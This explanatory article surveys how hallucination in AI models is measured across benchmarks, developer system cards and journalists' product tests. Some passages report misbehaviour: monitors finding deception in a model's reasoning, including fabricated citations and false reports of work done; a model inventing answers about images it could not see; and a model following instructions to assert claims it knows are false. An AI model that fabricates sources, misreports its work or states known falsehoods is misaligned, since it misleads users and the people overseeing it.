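The benchmark has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. Half of the questions on research draw on papers with between 5 and 30 citations. A second language model plays the user and generates two follow-up questions, one after each of the tested model's first two replies. Every question includes a request for in-text citations. To limit costs, the results for subjects other than coding come from 100 opening questions each.

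Outside coding, the judge samples up to five claims from each reply, looks for the cited sources, and checks whether they exist and support the claims, reading the full text of PDFs where necessary. For example, one model cited the SimpleQA paper for the claim that the benchmark's questions cover time-sensitive knowledge. The paper exists, but it stresses that reference answers should not change over time. In coding, the judge reads the whole reply and marks it as a hallucination if it contains an invented package, function or argument.

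Fan and colleagues then average the rates for the four subjects, which are the share of bad claims in three subjects and the share of bad replies in coding.

| Model | Weights | Hallucination rate without search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (thinking) | closed | 53.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | closed | 60.0% | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | closed | 61.9% | not tested |
| GPT-5 (thinking) | closed | 64.8% | not tested |
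| DeepSeek-V3.2 (chat) | open | 75.8% | not tested |
| GPT-5-mini | closed | 75.9% | not tested |
| GLM-4.7 (thinking) | open | 77.1% | not tested |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | closed | 79.5% | not tested |
| Kimi K2 (thinking) | open | 80.1% | not tested |
| GPT-5-nano | closed | 85.1% | not tested |

Newer models have since replaced most of those tested. A true statement also counts as a hallucination if the cited source does not support it, so a rate of 60% doesn't mean that 60% of Claude Opus 4.5's statements were false. This distinction matters more to a student who only wants the fact than to a lawyer who must file the citation.

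The open-weight models performed about as well as the smaller closed ones. Within each closed family, the larger models did better. For example, the hallucination rate fell from 85.1% for GPT-5-nano to 71.8% for GPT-5 without extended reasoning. The gap between the open-weight models and the closed flagships may therefore be due to size and training rather than to whether the weights are public.

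Search roughly halved Claude Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate, but the effect varied by subject. The rate fell from 84.0% to 29.6% on research questions but rose slightly in coding, from 25.7% to 29.0%. Search had the opposite effect on GPT-5.2 in coding and legal cases. It halved the model's coding rate, from 32.2% to 15.8%, and slightly raised its rate on legal cases, from 33.5% to 35.6%.

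Search prevents a much larger share of invented references than of false descriptions of real ones. On research questions, it cut GPT-5.2's reference failures from 28.1% of claims to 6.4%, while the share of claims that contained something the source did not support fell from 73.8% to 51.6%. The models could not open PDFs from the links they retrieved, so they often had to describe papers they had not read in full.

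With search, Claude Opus 4.5 had a rate of such content failures of only 29.5%. Fan and colleagues noticed that Claude cited more encyclopedic sources while GPT retrieved more research papers, and think this likely explains the difference. Some of Claude's advantage may come from citing pages that are easier to read. The comparison covers only two developers because the open-weight models had no built-in search in their APIs and the judge could not open Gemini's links.

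On the subjects that require citations, hallucination rates rose in later turns of a conversation, and models repeated between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references from the first turn. Single-question tests cannot detect these repeated errors. In coding, the rate fell over the conversation, probably because follow-up requests were narrower, such as fixing one function.

Fan and colleagues also asked models a separate set of 350 short questions to see when they abstain. Models tended to abstain when asked about invented artworks and papers, but often guessed about obscure real ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that obscure works leave some trace in the training data, enough to make a guess worthwhile, while invented works leave none. If so, tests that ask about invented things, as some of Bang and colleagues' tests do, may underestimate how often a model guesses about obscure real ones.

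### Keeping to a supplied document

A model that summarizes an article does not have to remember the facts, so a summarization test measures something different from AA-Omniscience. The software firm Vectara gives models a private collection of articles to summarize and ranks them by how often their summaries contain statements the articles don't support. According to DEV.co's *Hallucination Leaderboard*, the collection has more than 7,700 articles of 50 to 24,000 words, and a specialized model called HHEM-2.3 checks the summaries against them.

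Vectara also reports how often each model produces a summary and how long the summary is. Both figures are necessary for a fair comparison, because a model can reduce its errors by declining difficult articles or by writing two safe sentences about a long report.

Keeping the articles private makes it harder for developers to train on them, but it also prevents outsiders from reproducing the ranking. Outsiders can download an open version of the checker, HHEM-2.1, though it may not give the same results as the version Vectara uses.

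The choice of checker can affect measured hallucination rates. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) introduces FaithJudge, which gives a judge model examples of errors that people have marked in other models' summaries of the same articles. FaithJudge agreed with human judgments notably more often than existing automated methods. Small gaps on a leaderboard that uses an automatic checker are therefore weak evidence that one model is more faithful than another.

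Some newer tests also measure whether a whole piece of work is usable. The Harvey LAB-AA benchmark, which Artificial Analysis runs with the legal software firm Harvey, contains 120 private tasks from 24 areas of legal practice. Three judge models check each document against the source files, and one material hallucination reduces the task's score to zero, even if the work meets every other requirement. Artificial Analysis's MLCR-AA benchmark applies a similar rule to 60 questions about long medical records. A majority of its three judges must find the answer complete and free of claims that contradict the record.

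Under these strict rules, a model with a low error rate can still score low. If 1% of a model's statements are wrong and the errors are independent, a document with 100 statements has only a 37% chance of having no errors. A summary leaderboard could rank such a model highly, while a lawyer would find an error in almost two out of three documents of that length.

### Easy questions asked repeatedly

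The tests so far mostly ask each question once. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how consistently models answer easy questions. The researchers work at Google, which makes some of the tested models, but OpenAI models took first and second place.

The exam has 136 groups of four closely related prompts, and 79 of the groups include images. Tasks include counting mugs without steam, reading the colors of letters in a neon sign and putting words in order. The team kept a group only if at least three of four people solved its first prompt. Individual people got 90.8% of these first prompts right, typically in about a minute. At least one model on a panel also had to fail each candidate prompt, so the exam overrepresents tasks that confuse models. However, 16 of the 18 models in the main results came out after the team had written the prompts.

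Each model answered every prompt six times, without search or other tools. The team used these answers to calculate the chance that a single answer is right and the chance that a model gets all four prompts in a group right four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row. The table gives both figures at the highest effort setting tested, and the stricter figure at low effort.

| Model | One answer right | All 16 right | All 16 right, low effort |
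|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 74.3% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 68.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 86.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 63.1% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 94.1% | 76.6% | 56.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 65.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 61.1% |

Claude Opus 5.5 is less than 7 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single answers, but more than 29 points behind on 16 in a row. The smallest models do far worse. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scores 68.7% on single answers and 18.6% on 16 in a row.

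Gemini 4 Carbon's actual chance of 16 correct answers is 80.5%, whereas its 95.6% accuracy would imply only 49% if its errors were random. The difference arises because its failures are concentrated on particular prompts. Averaged across the models, about half of the shortfall comes from prompts that a model failed on all six attempts, and the rest from prompts it sometimes got right. Asking again can therefore expose some errors, but a model that is consistently wrong on a prompt may give the same answer every time.

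Models from different developers often fail on the same prompt. In one group of spatial reasoning prompts, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, while the three closely related versions caused few failures. All 18 models come from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, so this is evidence that closed models share specific errors. It does not show whether open-weight models would fail on the same prompts.

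Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of the wrong answers to visual perception, mainly misjudged positions and miscounted objects. In another 8%, the model accepted a false premise or answered the familiar version of a puzzle that had been changed. These errors are closer to the failures on AA-Omniscience. A wrong count stated as fact still fits the definition of hallucination used here, even though it isn't an invented fact, because it contradicts the photograph the user supplied.

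The comparison also depends on whether hedged errors count as hallucinations. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives on 39% of the prompts they failed, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. A second judge put the figures at 26%, 10% and 6%. If hedged errors don't count, Anthropic's models would have fewer hallucinations than their scores suggest. But the team did not check how often each model hedged when it was right, so it is unclear from these figures whether the hedges would help a user spot errors.

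Anthropic's models were also the only ones with answers blocked by safety filters. The exam counts a refusal as a failure, and refusals lowered Claude Opus 5.5's score by about 4 points on the measure of 16 correct answers. The penalty is reasonable in a test of reliability on harmless questions, but it means the score does not measure hallucination alone.

### What more reasoning does to errors

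API users can often choose how much effort a current model spends on reasoning before it answers. More reasoning helps most when the model can work out or check the answer from what it already has. In the repeated-question exam, raising Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high effort increased its chance of 16 correct answers from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision tasks. The effect also differs between closely related models, and Gemini 4 Neon gained nothing overall from extra effort.

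Reasoning adds little when the answer is a fact the model does not have, such as a stranger's birthday. On AA-Omniscience, Claude Fable 5.2's accuracy rises from 77% at high effort to 79% at maximum effort, and its share of wrong answers falls from about 13% to 12%.

In long answers, some reasoning greatly reduced GPT-5.2's hallucination rate, but additional effort had no consistent effect. On HalluHard's legal questions, the rate was 46.4% without reasoning, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Claude Opus 4.5's rate stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every setting tested, but its number of distinct references rose from 734 to 1,073 with higher effort, so readers would have more sources to check.

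Reasoning did not lower the average hallucination rate of DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model, on HalluHard. The rate was 75.8% without reasoning and 76.8% with it. Fan and colleagues also found that reasoning made GPT-5.2 abstain more often on their short questions, especially about obscure things, while DeepSeek-V3.2 showed the opposite trend. The direction of the effect on abstention therefore differed between the open-weight model and the closed one. The two models differ in much besides openness, so the result does not show that closed models in general benefit more from reasoning.

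*HalluWorld* (2026) tests models against artificial worlds in which the testers define every fact. On its hardest questions, reasoning lowered the hallucination rate from 19.5% to 17.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 20.0% to 17.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI's older o3 had the lowest rate in the published comparison, at 15.5%, ahead of GPT-5.5 with reasoning at 17.1%. Newer models are therefore not always more reliable, even on a test that does not depend on real-world knowledge.

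### Why the rankings disagree

The table compares four of the closed models that have results on both AA-Omniscience and HalluHard. The settings are not identical, particularly for GPT-5, but the differences in results are large enough to be informative.

| Model | AA-Omniscience accuracy | AA hallucination rate | HalluHard rate without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43% | 58% | 60.0% |
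| Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | 88% | 61.9% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 39% | 81% | 64.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16% | 26% | 79.5% |

Of the four models, Claude Haiku 4.5 has by far the lowest AA hallucination rate but the highest HalluHard rate. Gemini 3 Pro's AA rate is 30 points higher than Claude Opus 4.5's, but their HalluHard rates are almost the same. HalluHard performance seems to correlate more closely with how much a model knows than with how readily it abstains, though any pattern across only four models is tentative.

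The instructions probably explain much of this. AA-Omniscience tells the model that abstaining is better than answering wrongly, and a small model can follow that advice by declining most questions. HalluHard asks for an explanation with sources, and Fan and colleagues found that models abstained much less in long answers than in short ones. A model that can say "I don't know" to a single question may still fill a long answer with unsupported details.

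The latest models also rank differently on different tests. Claude Fable 5.2 comes first on AA-Omniscience for accuracy and net score, but ninth of 18 in the repeated-question exam. GPT-6.2 Astra leads that exam but is not among the top three entries on AA-Omniscience for accuracy, net score or AA hallucination rate. Gemini 4 Carbon ties for the lowest AA hallucination rate and comes fifth in the exam. Much of the exam tests visual perception, which AA-Omniscience does not test at all, so a model's rank on one is a poor guide to its rank on the other.

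The most useful test for choosing a model is the one closest to the intended work. AA-Omniscience suits a service that answers specialist questions from memory and is allowed to abstain. HalluHard is closer to research assistance, for which its results with search matter more than its results without search. None of these rankings can replace a trial on the user's own questions, with the same prompt, search tool and effort setting as the finished service.

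## What developers report about their own models

Only developers can measure how often a model misleads users in ordinary conversations, because outside testers can't see what people ask and have to choose their own questions. Developers report some of these measurements in system cards, which describe their tests of a model at release. OpenAI published error rates on real ChatGPT conversations in August 2025, but it has since changed which conversations it tests.

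### Answering old conversations with a new model

To measure hallucination, OpenAI takes past ChatGPT conversations, removes identifying details, and has the new model write its own reply at a point where an earlier model replied. A judge model picks out the factual claims in the new reply and checks them on the web. OpenAI then calculates the share of claims that are wrong and the share of responses that contain an error.

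OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives both figures for four models in its chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*. Two of the models, o3 and gpt-5-thinking, reason at length before answering, while GPT-4o and gpt-5-main answer quickly. All four could search the web, as ChatGPT does by default.

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
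|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 (its predecessor) | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o (its predecessor) | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The first column counts both minor and major errors, and the second counts only major ones. Together, the first and last columns imply that o3 made slightly more than one wrong claim per response, and gpt-5-thinking made about one every three responses. Since only 22% of o3's responses had a major error, most of its errors were either minor or concentrated in a few responses. The newer gpt-5-main had a lower error rate than GPT-4o, but it also made fewer correct claims per response.

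These rates are for individual models, not for GPT-5 as a product. In ChatGPT, a router chose between the fast model and the reasoning model for each question, and users who reached their limit got smaller versions. If the two main models each made half of the claims, about 7% of claims would be wrong.

OpenAI also had people check claims that the judge had extracted, and they agreed with the judge on 75% of them. When OpenAI inspected the disagreements, it found that the judge tended to catch errors that people missed. The 75% is not a margin of error for the table, because the checked claims probably contained more errors than gpt-5-thinking's usual answers. If the judge mostly disagreed by finding extra errors, it must have marked a far larger share of those claims as wrong than gpt-5-thinking's error rate of 4.5%. The judge's mistakes matter less for comparing models, provided it makes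 them about equally often for each.

OpenAI also tested its models on public questions from LongFact, a set of prompts for detailed answers about objects or concepts, and FActScore, a set of prompts for biographies of notable people. To grade each answer, o3 listed its claims, checked them in batches of ten with a browser, and marked each one true, false or unsure. With browsing on, gpt-5-thinking had an error rate of 0.7% to 1.0%, compared with 4.5% to 5.7% for o3, according to OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. Bias toward itself can't explain the gap, because o3 judged its own answers and still had the highest error rate of the five models.

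gpt-5-thinking did better on the public questions than in real conversations. Its error rate was about 1% on the public questions, compared with 4.5% in the conversations, and its advantage over o3 was about sixfold rather than threefold. A developer that published only the public test would have overstated the model's reliability to users.

With browsing off, gpt-5-thinking still made less than a fifth as many errors as o3 on LongFact and FActScore. The gap was much smaller on SimpleQA, also without web access, where gpt-5-thinking got 55% right and 40% wrong, compared with 54% and 46% for o3. The fast models were similarly close, with 47% wrong for gpt-5-main and 52% for GPT-4o. The smallest model, gpt-5-thinking-nano, got 11% right and 31% wrong. The gap probably differs between benchmarks because a model writing a biography can leave out facts it is unsure of, whereas a SimpleQA question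 asks for one particular fact, which the model must know, guess or decline to give.

In April 2025, before it published the GPT-5 figures, OpenAI reported that o3 and o4-mini hallucinated more than an earlier reasoning model on PersonQA, its test of facts about people. Candid.Technology's *OpenAI report claims its latest models hallucinate more* cites the company's explanation that o3 made more claims overall, and so more correct and more false ones, though OpenAI also said the cause needed more research. The August chart is consistent with this explanation, because o3 made the most correct and the most incorrect claims per response of the four models.

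### From ordinary conversations to known failures

In December 2025, OpenAI still tested GPT-5.2 on prompts that represented ordinary use. Its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes GPT-5.2 Thinking as on par with or slightly better than its predecessors. With browsing on, fewer than 1% of the model's claims were wrong in each of five fields: business research, finance and tax, law, academic essays, and news.

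When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 questions about scientific charts but removed the images, the model still answered in 54% of cases, and in 88.8% when the prompt also demanded a strict format such as a single integer. GPT-5.1 Thinking answered in about 34% of cases with or without the format requirement. OpenAI attributes part of the increase to GPT-5.2 putting format instructions ahead of admitting that it could not see an image. A low average hallucination rate in ordinary use can therefore hide situations in which a model usually invents an answer.

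In 2026, OpenAI began testing its models on harder conversations. The table covers these tests from the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). "Flagged" conversations are those in which users of earlier models reported a factual error.

| Model and release | Conversations | Compared with | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, April | Flagged | GPT-5.4 | Claims "23% more likely" to be correct, errors in 3% fewer responses |
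| GPT-5.5 Instant, May | Flagged, high-stakes, fact-heavy | GPT-5.3 Instant | 37.3% fewer false claims on flagged, 52.5% fewer on high-stakes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | Flagged | GPT-5.5 | Slightly fewer errors, significantly fewer repeats of the flagged error |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August version | Flagged, high-stakes, fact-heavy | GPT-5.5 Instant | Error rates about 60% lower on all three |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | Flagged | GPT-5.6 Sol | Substantially fewer errors, significantly fewer repeats |

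The high-stakes prompts cover difficult medical, legal and financial questions. OpenAI says in its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) that results on the three sets do not reflect how common errors are in ordinary use, because it chose the prompts most likely to cause hallucinations. It gives the same warning for GPT-6 Astra, where it expects error rates on flagged conversations to be far higher than the true rate in production.

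Testing on hard conversations is useful for research because, if a model errs on only 1% of ordinary claims, detecting an improvement takes a very large sample. But a test set built from user complaints tends to favor the newer model. Suppose two models each fail on five of 100 prompts, with no overlap. If the test includes only prompts on which users caught the older model failing, the older model will fail every one and the newer model none, even though they are equally reliable overall. OpenAI's set draws on more than one earlier model, which reduces this bias but doesn't remove it.

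This bias should be strongest when the test counts repeats of the exact error that a user reported. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) shows this pattern. GPT-5.6 Sol repeated reported errors much less often than GPT-5.5 but made only slightly fewer errors in total. Deliberate work on reported errors could produce the same pattern. Users also can't report errors they don't notice, and those may do the most harm.

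GPT-5.5 improved on GPT-5.4 much more when measured by claim than by response, which OpenAI attributes to GPT-5.5 making more claims per response. If GPT-5.5's claims were literally "23% more likely" to be correct, at most 81% of GPT-5.4's claims could have been correct, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. OpenAI may mean that 23% fewer claims were wrong.

Suppose that reading is right, that GPT-5.4 made 10 claims per response with a 10% error rate, and that errors are independent. The chance of at least one error in a response is then 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. If the error rate falls to 7.7% but the model makes 12.5 claims, the chance is still 63%. The extra claims cancel almost all of the benefit for someone who needs a response with no errors, though a reader who wants as many true facts as possible is better off.

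OpenAI also changed which errors count toward its response-level rate. In the GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 cards, it counted responses with at least one major error. From GPT-5.5 Instant on, it counted responses with any factual error, which raises the rate even if the answers stay the same.

### Forecasts for ordinary traffic

OpenAI still tests models on representative conversations. Since GPT-5.4, it has used these conversations mainly to forecast other problems, such as disallowed content and deception, and one of the deception categories is fabricated facts. The new model writes a replacement for the last reply in each sampled conversation, and a judge model labels the result. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI used only conversations from people who let it use their data to improve its models, and excluded those with images or audio.

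The forecast for GPT-5.5 showed more fabricated facts than for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI suspected that part of the increase came from removing personal details to protect users' privacy, presumably because the judge may have counted true statements as fabricated when it could no longer match them to what the user had written. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI describes the rate of fabricated facts as very low but adds that the judge for this category is less precise.

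OpenAI also measured the error in such forecasts by simulating GPT-5.5 on its own past conversations and comparing the result with what GPT-5.5 had actually done. For deception and similar behavior, the median error was a factor of 1.5. If a forecast of 10 cases per 100,000 turns were off by that factor, the true rate would be about 7 or 15. Forecasts this accurate are good enough to rule out a tenfold increase, but not to establish a 20% improvement. OpenAI's main predictions compare two simulated models, which removes some of the error.

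Developers can also read a model's hidden reasoning, which outsiders usually cannot. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI ran monitors over the reasoning in a large sample of test traffic and found deception in 1.6% of cases, down from 7.7% for GPT-5.1. Its definition of deception includes fabricated citations, false reports of work done, and answers that sound more confident than the reasoning behind them. It excludes honest mistakes, so the 1.6% is not a hallucination rate. But the monitoring helps show whether the model had reason to doubt its answer, which checks of the final text miss.

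### Anthropic and Google use fixed questions

Anthropic reports results on fixed sets of questions that the model answers from memory. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on the card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model got 60.1% of a set called 100Q-Hard right and was unsure on 12.9%, so it got at most 27% wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 got 41% right. Anthropic also tested for false answers in 12 languages with ECLeKTic, a Google question set. Its questions come from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language when Google collected them, so the test can show whether a model can produce a fact in one language but not in another.

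*Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, Anthropic's September 2026 card, covers two products that use the same model. Fable is Mythos with added safety classifiers. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 when answering questions from memory. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower.

Mythos 5.1's net score fell while its counts of right and wrong answers both rose, so it must have added slightly more wrong answers than right ones. This barely lowered the score with a penalty of one point per wrong answer, but a penalty of three points would have clearly lowered it.

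Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 more often follows instructions to assert claims it can identify as false, when it assesses the harm as low. A false answer in a product can therefore result from the deploying company's instructions, even when the model could have answered correctly.

Google's model cards center on a table of benchmark scores. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists a card for Gemini 4 Argon, updated on October 13, 2026. The cards can give readers outdated information about a model's weaknesses. For example, the known limitations section of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash*, from May 2026, refers readers to the card for Gemini 3 Flash, a model from December 2025.

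In its announcement of the FACTS test suite, Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini 3 Pro got 72.1% of SimpleQA Verified right, up from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and that the error rate on the FACTS recall test fell by 35%. These figures measure accuracy and do not separate wrong answers from abstentions. The distinction matters to users because Gemini 3 Pro gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining on 88% of the AA-Omniscience questions it did not get right.

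### Which figures can be compared

Two models in the same card have usually been given the same prompts and scored by the same judge, so the direction of the difference between them is fairly reliable. Figures from different cards are harder to compare, even when one company tested the same model twice. In August 2025, 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims were incorrect and 4.8% of its responses contained a major error. In December, the figures for the same model were 1.1% and 7.3%, according to Aigazine's report of the chart values in the GPT-5.2 card.

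One measure fell by three quarters while the other rose by half. An update to the model is unlikely to have caused both changes, so OpenAI probably changed the sample, the judge or the way it counts. The December card shows errors falling from 1.1% to 0.8% with GPT-5.2, whereas comparing that 0.8% with the 4.5% from August would suggest a fall of more than 80%. If a rate can shift this much between two tests of one model, there is little point in comparing it with a rate someone else measured on an open-weight model.

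OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant*, the announcement of that model, reports that it made 52.5% fewer false claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol cut the error rate by roughly another 60%. Together, that would be a reduction of about 81% in three months, but only if OpenAI used the same prompts and the same judge. The cards describe the prompt sets in the same words, but they do not establish that the prompts or the judge stayed the same.

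Model names add to the confusion because different models can have the same name. For example, OpenAI kept the July version of GPT-5.6 Sol in its coding and work products when it released the August version in ChatGPT. Smaller updates also change the hallucination rate. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that the share of wrong answers on SimpleQA rose from 49% for the August 2025 version of GPT-5 to 52% for the October version, while accuracy fell from 46% to 44%.

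Cards now go out of date within weeks. OpenAI published the card for GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, updated GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in October, and published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* lists the October updates separately.

Only shared public tests allow a comparison across developers. Mythos Preview got 70.2% on SimpleQA Verified, according to the notes on Anthropic's card, and Gemini 3 Pro got 72.1% in Google's own test. The test has 1,000 questions, so sampling error alone could easily produce a two-point gap, and the prompts or settings may also have differed. Verbal summaries are even harder to compare, because each company measured its new model against its own earlier one. Anthropic describes hallucination in Claude Sonnet 5 as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6, and OpenAI reports "substantially fewer" errors for GPT-6 Astra.

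### What outsiders can check

Anyone with API access can rerun SimpleQA, SimpleQA Verified and the public part of AA-Omniscience. The LongFact and FActScore tests are also largely reproducible, because OpenAI published the exact grading prompts with the GPT-5 results. Testers could use the same procedure on open-weight models, but their figures would match OpenAI's only if they used the same judge model, which may become unavailable as companies retire old models.

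Privacy is a good reason to keep ChatGPT conversations closed, but it means outsiders cannot rerun the tests on them. OpenAI could still disclose more without releasing any conversations. The GPT-5 card's section on hallucinations omits the number of conversations, which readers need to judge whether a small difference is real. The same section in the later cards discussed here no longer reports how often people agreed with the judge.

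Developers have an interest in reporting favorable numbers, but their system cards also contain unfavorable ones. OpenAI published the poor results on PersonQA and on missing images, and Anthropic published the lower net score of Mythos 5.1. Selective reporting is easier to see in their announcements. OpenAI gave the reductions of 52.5% and 37.3% in its announcement of GPT-5.5 Instant, but put the warning that the prompts did not represent ordinary use in the system card.

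The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on how much they disclose about their models, has recorded a decline in disclosure. OpenAI's reporting on hallucination in its system cards fits that trend only partly. The company now explains its forecasting method in more detail than in 2025 and reports the method's errors. But it says its main hallucination tests for the 2026 models discussed here do not represent ordinary use. It last published overall rates for typical ChatGPT conversations for GPT-5.2 and earlier models, which it has since replaced.

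## Errors found in products people use

Journalists and fact-checkers have no access to real conversations, so they test the finished products with questions people might ask. Web search, hidden instructions or an overnight change of model can each cause or prevent errors in these products.

### Journalists grade answers about the news

One of the largest product tests is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. In June and July 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages and graded more than 3,000 answers to questions about the news. They called a problem significant if it could materially mislead the user, according to the toolkit issued with the results.

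By that standard, 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. Tech Brew's *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems* (2025) breaks this down into sourcing problems in 31% of answers, accuracy problems in 20% and missing context in 14%. These shares total more than 45% because some answers had more than one problem. When the journalists also counted minor problems, 81% of answers had at least one, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

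The 45% is not a hallucination rate, although the headline *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report* could be read that way. It includes answers with missing or weak links, and a true sentence with a bad link is not a hallucination. The 20% is closer because it covers invented details and outdated information, but it leaves out sourcing problems that are also false statements, such as a claim that a broadcaster reported something it never did. The share of answers with a serious false statement was probably between 20% and 45%.

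Gemini did far worse than the other assistants, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of sourcing. The EBU and BBC found serious sourcing problems in 72% of Gemini's answers, compared with less than 25% for every other assistant. If each assistant supplied a quarter of the answers, the other three had significant problems in about 35% of theirs on average, so the overall rate of 45% doesn't describe a typical assistant well.

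Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first on SimpleQA Verified only a couple of months later. The journalists may have used a smaller Gemini model through the app, but either way, SimpleQA Verified tests recall without sources, so it could not have revealed the sourcing problem.

The BBC published a smaller version of the study in February 2025, in which 51% of answers had significant problems. In the second round, the figure was 37% for the BBC's own questions and 45% overall. Comparing the 51% with the 45% would understate the improvement, because the 45% includes 21 other broadcasters. The 37% is also a more useful baseline for judging later products, though only for questions like the BBC's. The EBU was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis (EBU, 2025). OpenAI and Google have since replaced their models several times, so the published percentages describe the assistants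 of mid-2025.

### False claims that are still spreading

In February 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact began testing chatbots on questions that were hard because nobody had yet published a reliable answer. Just before publishing a fact check, its staff put a neutrally worded question about the claim to several Gemini models, ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. Full Fact (2026) reported in August that they had recorded 39 major errors in five months, on subjects such as AI-generated images, wars and royal quarrels.

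Some of the chatbots gave the right answer a few days later, often citing Full Fact's own article. Because the web had changed, a tester who arrived a week later would have recorded a lower error rate even if the model had not changed. But Full Fact also got misinformation after its articles had appeared.

Judging the chatbots' reliability from the 39 errors requires knowing the total number of answers. The error rate would be about 20% for 200 answers and 4% for 1,000.

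NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, uses a fixed number of questions, so it can report a rate. In each round it takes ten false claims circulating online and asks about each as three different types of user would, for a total of 30 prompts per chatbot. NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor* describes one of the three as an innocent user seeking facts. Averaging over these invented users doesn't give a rate for ordinary use, because nobody knows how often real people ask in each of these ways.

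In September 2025, NewsGuard (2025) reported that ten chatbots repeated the false claims 35% of the time, up from 18% a year before. NewsGuard counts refusals to judge a claim separately from misinformation, so part of the rise could come from chatbots refusing less. For example, a chatbot that declines 30 of 100 prompts and repeats the false claim in 18 is wrong in 26% of the 70 answers it gives. If it stopped declining and were just as reliable when it answered, its rate of repeating false claims would rise from 18% to 26%.

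NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reported that the figure had fallen to a little over 28% by January 2026. That round added an eleventh chatbot, from DeepSeek, whose models are open-weight. If the other ten had stayed at 35%, a perfect score for DeepSeek would have lowered the average only to 32%, so adding it can't explain the whole fall. The other chatbots may have improved, or the ten new claims may have been easier, but ten claims are too few to tell which.

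NewsGuard also worked with the American broadcaster NPR on a test of falsehoods spread by China, Iran and Russia. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reports that chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and spread them uncritically less often than search engines did. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than the chatbots.

### The same questions every day

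After its trial, Full Fact set up a Public Interest AI Trust Benchmark to test leading chatbots on the same questions every day. It published the first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, in autumn 2026, after ten weeks of testing. The tests covered five models, according to Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds*.

For this report, Full Fact's team graded the repeated answers to 22 questions by hand, using five criteria. The questions ranged from simple facts to disputed civic subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Full Fact published the questions and its reference answers in an appendix, so a developer who disputes a grade can point to the exact disagreement.

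| Criterion | What the graders looked for |
|---|---|
| Factuality | Accurate, verifiable claims and a fair account of the evidence |
| Transparency | Good sources, admitted uncertainty, facts kept apart from opinion |
| Timeliness | Current information, and some recognition when it may be stale |
| Consistency | Materially the same answer over time and across wordings |
| Civic responsibility | Balance on democratic questions, without amplifying misinformation |

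Factuality comes closest to measuring hallucination. Timeliness overlaps with factuality, because a chatbot that presents last year's benefit rate as this year's is making a false statement. A chatbot can fail on transparency without saying anything false.

Full Fact calls the overall results mixed. The chatbots answered many questions accurately, and none repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive civic questions. They did better than the earlier trial might suggest, probably because that trial asked about new claims, while the misinformation about subjects like asylum support is older and has already been rebutted.

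Chatbots repeatedly presented outdated information as current, including policies and figures that had since changed. Several also gave one answer for the whole United Kingdom when England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have different rules. A grader who checks only the English rule can mark such an answer correct even though it may be wrong for a reader in Glasgow. The chatbots also varied in how clearly they credited their sources.

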